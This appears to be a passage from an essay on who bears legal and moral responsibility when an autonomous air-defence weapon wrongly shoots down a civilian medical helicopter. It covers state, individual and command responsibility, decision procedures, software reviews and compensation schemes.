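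Other replies spread responsibility more widely. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* divides it along the military chain of command. Miller's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) combines collective responsibility with institutional design, and would prohibit weapons with nobody on the loop while allowing some supervised ones under strict conditions. Wood's *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that someone is almost always plainly responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon. Bo's *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) likewise denies that mistakes in war must leave gaps in accountability.

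A person nearly always makes the decision to deploy an AI system, but when several people share the blame for what it does, each share can become very small. If an engineer skipped one test, a staff officer shortened a briefing and a commander didn't ask about either, each may have done too little wrong to deserve much punishment, even though together they caused several deaths.

Leaving the machine off is also a decision. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a commander may carry some guilt for knowingly choosing a familiar but less discriminating human process over a more precise but less proven AI system. If the battery's commander keeps the firing mode off during a mass raid, he or she should also have to explain the drones that got through.

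### Three kinds of legal responsibility

**State responsibility** can apply even when no individual is guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 and Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may owe compensation if they break the rules. This still holds when they use an autonomous weapon, because they switched it on. But if an accident happens even though the crew took every feasible precaution, the state may have broken no rule. Governments sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

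**Liability for one's own order** is criminal and personal, and it usually depends on what the commander intended or knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who honestly expects the battery to shoot only at drones has committed neither crime, even if that expectation is careless.

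Some courts and lawyers would accept a lower standard, such as *dolus eventualis*, which roughly means foreseeing a result and going ahead regardless. That would cover a commander who knew the classifier often confused helicopters with drones and switched it on anyway. But according to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an article by Marta Bo, even this standard would often not be met when people and machines select targets together, partly because the machine changes what its users perceive and know.

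Accidents for which no one is guilty of a crime happened long before AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Humans chose the target and fired, believing it was a different building. The US military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. Autonomous weapons may make such cases more common, but they would still occur if the weapons were banned.

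**Command responsibility** makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor has to show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because the commander doesn't have to have intended the crime, the doctrine looks like a convenient way to assign responsibility for a machine's decisions.

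*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) explains why the doctrine of command responsibility fits AI weapons badly. Courts look for evidence of effective control, such as the power to discipline, promote and give orders to people. The doctrine also requires that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine can't do because it can't form criminal intent. Finally, commanders must punish offenders or report them to the authorities, and a machine can be retrained but not prosecuted.

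The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the outward act should be enough to hold a commander liable. A commander can be liable for a killing by a subordinate who is excused, for example because of mental illness, so perhaps a commander could also be liable for a killing by a machine that has no guilty mind. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional among people, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. This seems right. Without a crime by somebody else, the doctrine of command responsibility would in effect create a new offence of supervising a weapon badly, and it would be fairer for legislators to define that offence openly.

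Command responsibility still applies to what people do with the machine. If the duty officer deliberately used the gun against civilian aircraft, and the commander knew and did nothing, the commander could be guilty, as with any other weapon.

### What the commander must know before an attack

The law of war judges a commander mainly on the decision rather than its outcome. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability* says compliance depends on the attacker's judgment, given the circumstances when they decided to attack. Neither a helicopter's destruction nor a night without accidents therefore proves whether the commander obeyed the law. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information.

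| Duty | What it requires | What the battery's commander needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military targets. | How often the classifier labels helicopters as drones at night and in this weather, and what it does with unfamiliar objects |
| Proportionality | Expect no excessive civilian harm. | Where shells and wreckage could land, who is likely to be there, and how many shots the gun may fire |
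| Precautions | Verify targets, choose less harmful methods and call off unlawful attacks, as far as feasible. | What can confirm a label, whether a slower mode would be enough, how quickly the crew can stop the gun, and who will report a new flight |

A commander doesn't need to read the code. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, points out that soldiers can fire a mortar without understanding Newtonian physics, provided that its designers understood how it works. The Pentagon's directive likewise requires training that teaches commanders and operators a weapon's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. DiNapoli adds that testing can provide understanding even if nobody can trace a system's inner workings, just as Kepler described planetary motion decades before Newton explained it. But the comparison with planets is imperfect, because an enemy may well change its drones to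 fool the classifier.

Diplomats have tried to turn some of these requirements into rules. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes an April 2026 text by the chair of the UN expert group, which calls for a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate and control, a defined area of operation and a way to switch the weapon off in time. The weapon also must not be able to change its own mission significantly. Elliot Winter, who wrote the commentary, objects that the text does not specify how far an operator must be able to intervene.

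### Three versions of one mistaken shot

In each version, the classifier labels the medical helicopter "enemy attack drone" and the gun destroys it. The helicopter is civilian, so the law of war protects it. If the battery had shot down one of the army's own drones, the case would mostly be a matter of military discipline.

Suppose an AI system identifies a helicopter as a drone and an officer approves the shot. A helicopter flies slowly enough to give the officer about a minute to check. If the camera clearly showed a helicopter and the officer approved the shot without looking, the officer was careless and could face discipline or, in some countries, prosecution for negligence. It probably wasn't a war crime, because the officer believed the target was a drone. An officer who recognised the helicopter and approved the shot anyway would be guilty of a war crime.

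If the screen showed the officer only the label, much of the responsibility moves to whoever designed the screen and to the commander who accepted it. The same is true if the commander required 200 approvals a shift. In either case, the officer's approval is poor evidence of who made the decision.

**An officer was supervising but did not stop the attack.** The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* introduces another article by Bo, on whether failing to stop a weapon that is launching an unlawful attack is a war crime. To convict someone for failing to act, a court would generally need to find that the person had a duty to act, could have acted, and had the required state of mind.

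With the original settings, the gun takes 2 seconds to aim and fire once the label appears, but the officer needs 13 seconds to stop it. The officer could not have prevented the first shot and shouldn't be blamed for it. The commander who relied on that supervision should be questioned, and so should the engineers if they had told the commander it would work. If the commander had added a 12-second wait before those 2 seconds, the gun would have fired after 14 seconds, and an alert officer could have stopped it just in time. An officer who was looking at a phone would then have neglected a duty, and one who saw the helicopter and chose to let the gun fire might have committed a war crime. Even with the original settings, the officer knows about the fault after the first shot. If a rescue helicopter arrives and the officer has left the gun on, it is much harder to call the next death an accident.

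The commander signed the order at 20:00, and the gun shot down the helicopter at 02:00 with nobody watching. Investigators should start with what the commander knew when signing. If the airspace was closed and the classifier had passed tests that included helicopters at night, the commander may have accepted a risk of around one wrong shot in 1,000 nights. The commander should have to explain why that risk was acceptable, but may be guilty of nothing. If the commander had read a report that the classifier often failed on helicopters and signed anyway, the decision was reckless. If the staff had removed that report from the file before the commander saw it, they deserve more of the blame.

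DiNapoli gives a useful way to separate bad instructions from bad equipment. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. If several men in the area wore blue hats, the fault lies mainly with the people who chose the description. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with those who built and tested it. Similarly, if the battery's order did not exclude helicopters, investigators should question the commander. If it did but the sensors failed to recognize this one, they should begin with the designers and testers.

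Events after 20:00 matter too. Perhaps the hospital telephoned headquarters at 01:30 to report an emergency flight, and nobody told the battery. The duty to suspend an attack doesn't end when the commander signs the order, so the commander has to arrange for someone to receive such calls and act on them.

### Procedures, records and statutory duties

Unit procedures can help when people make decisions without enough information. The Cove sets out five draft procedures for strikes recommended by AI. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item. Someone flags recommendations that rest on doubtful data or a recently updated model. A second person must authorise riskier strikes. The legal officer asks five set questions, and the unit reviews the strike afterwards.

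Of the five, the legal officer's questions may be the most useful, because one is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. At the battery, the approving officer would have to look at the camera picture or call the hospital to answer it. Another is, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" The flag is weaker, since it adds paperwork without stopping the strike. Reading out a confidence score can also become a formality, and none of this helps once a gun is about to fire by itself. The commander would have to go through the questions before signing an order given in advance.

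Decision records can help investigators, who often can't tell who knew what. A record for the battery should include the test results the commander saw, the risk the commander accepted, the software version and the name of the person who could revoke the order. It should also include decisions to leave the firing mode off. Otherwise, commanders will learn that they can get into trouble for using the machine but not for holding back. A record won't correct a bad decision, and if the government keeps it secret, the army may learn from it but the families won't learn much.

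Reviewing software again after it changes could keep a commander from relying on outdated assurances. Australia already commits to a legal review when it acquires a weapon, and The Cove proposes another for decision-support software when its model changes. DiNapoli points out that American weapons reviews often don't cover software that only nominates targets. Reviewing it would give commanders better information, though a full legal review of every small update would be too slow. A sensible trigger for a new review would be a change that affects which targets the software suggests or the confidence it assigns them.

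A statute could deal with careless decisions that don't amount to war crimes by making it an offence to authorise a weapon without checking its test results and limits, or to assign a supervisor who obviously can't stop the weapon in time. This would be clearer than stretching command responsibility to cover machines, and many armed forces already punish neglect of duty. The commander's duty would have to depend on what they could reasonably find out. A legal duty on suppliers to disclose known faults would help when the commander never had the facts.

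None of these measures helps much when everyone did their job and the helicopter was still shot down. For such cases, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm done by their autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. Simpson and Müller's argument supports a similar policy. They draw a comparison with a company that sells a malaria drug known to cause hallucinations in a few patients. The company may be right to sell the drug and still owe those patients compensation. For the same reason, a state that accepts a small risk to civilians to protect a power station could owe compensation to the families of the people aboard the helicopter.
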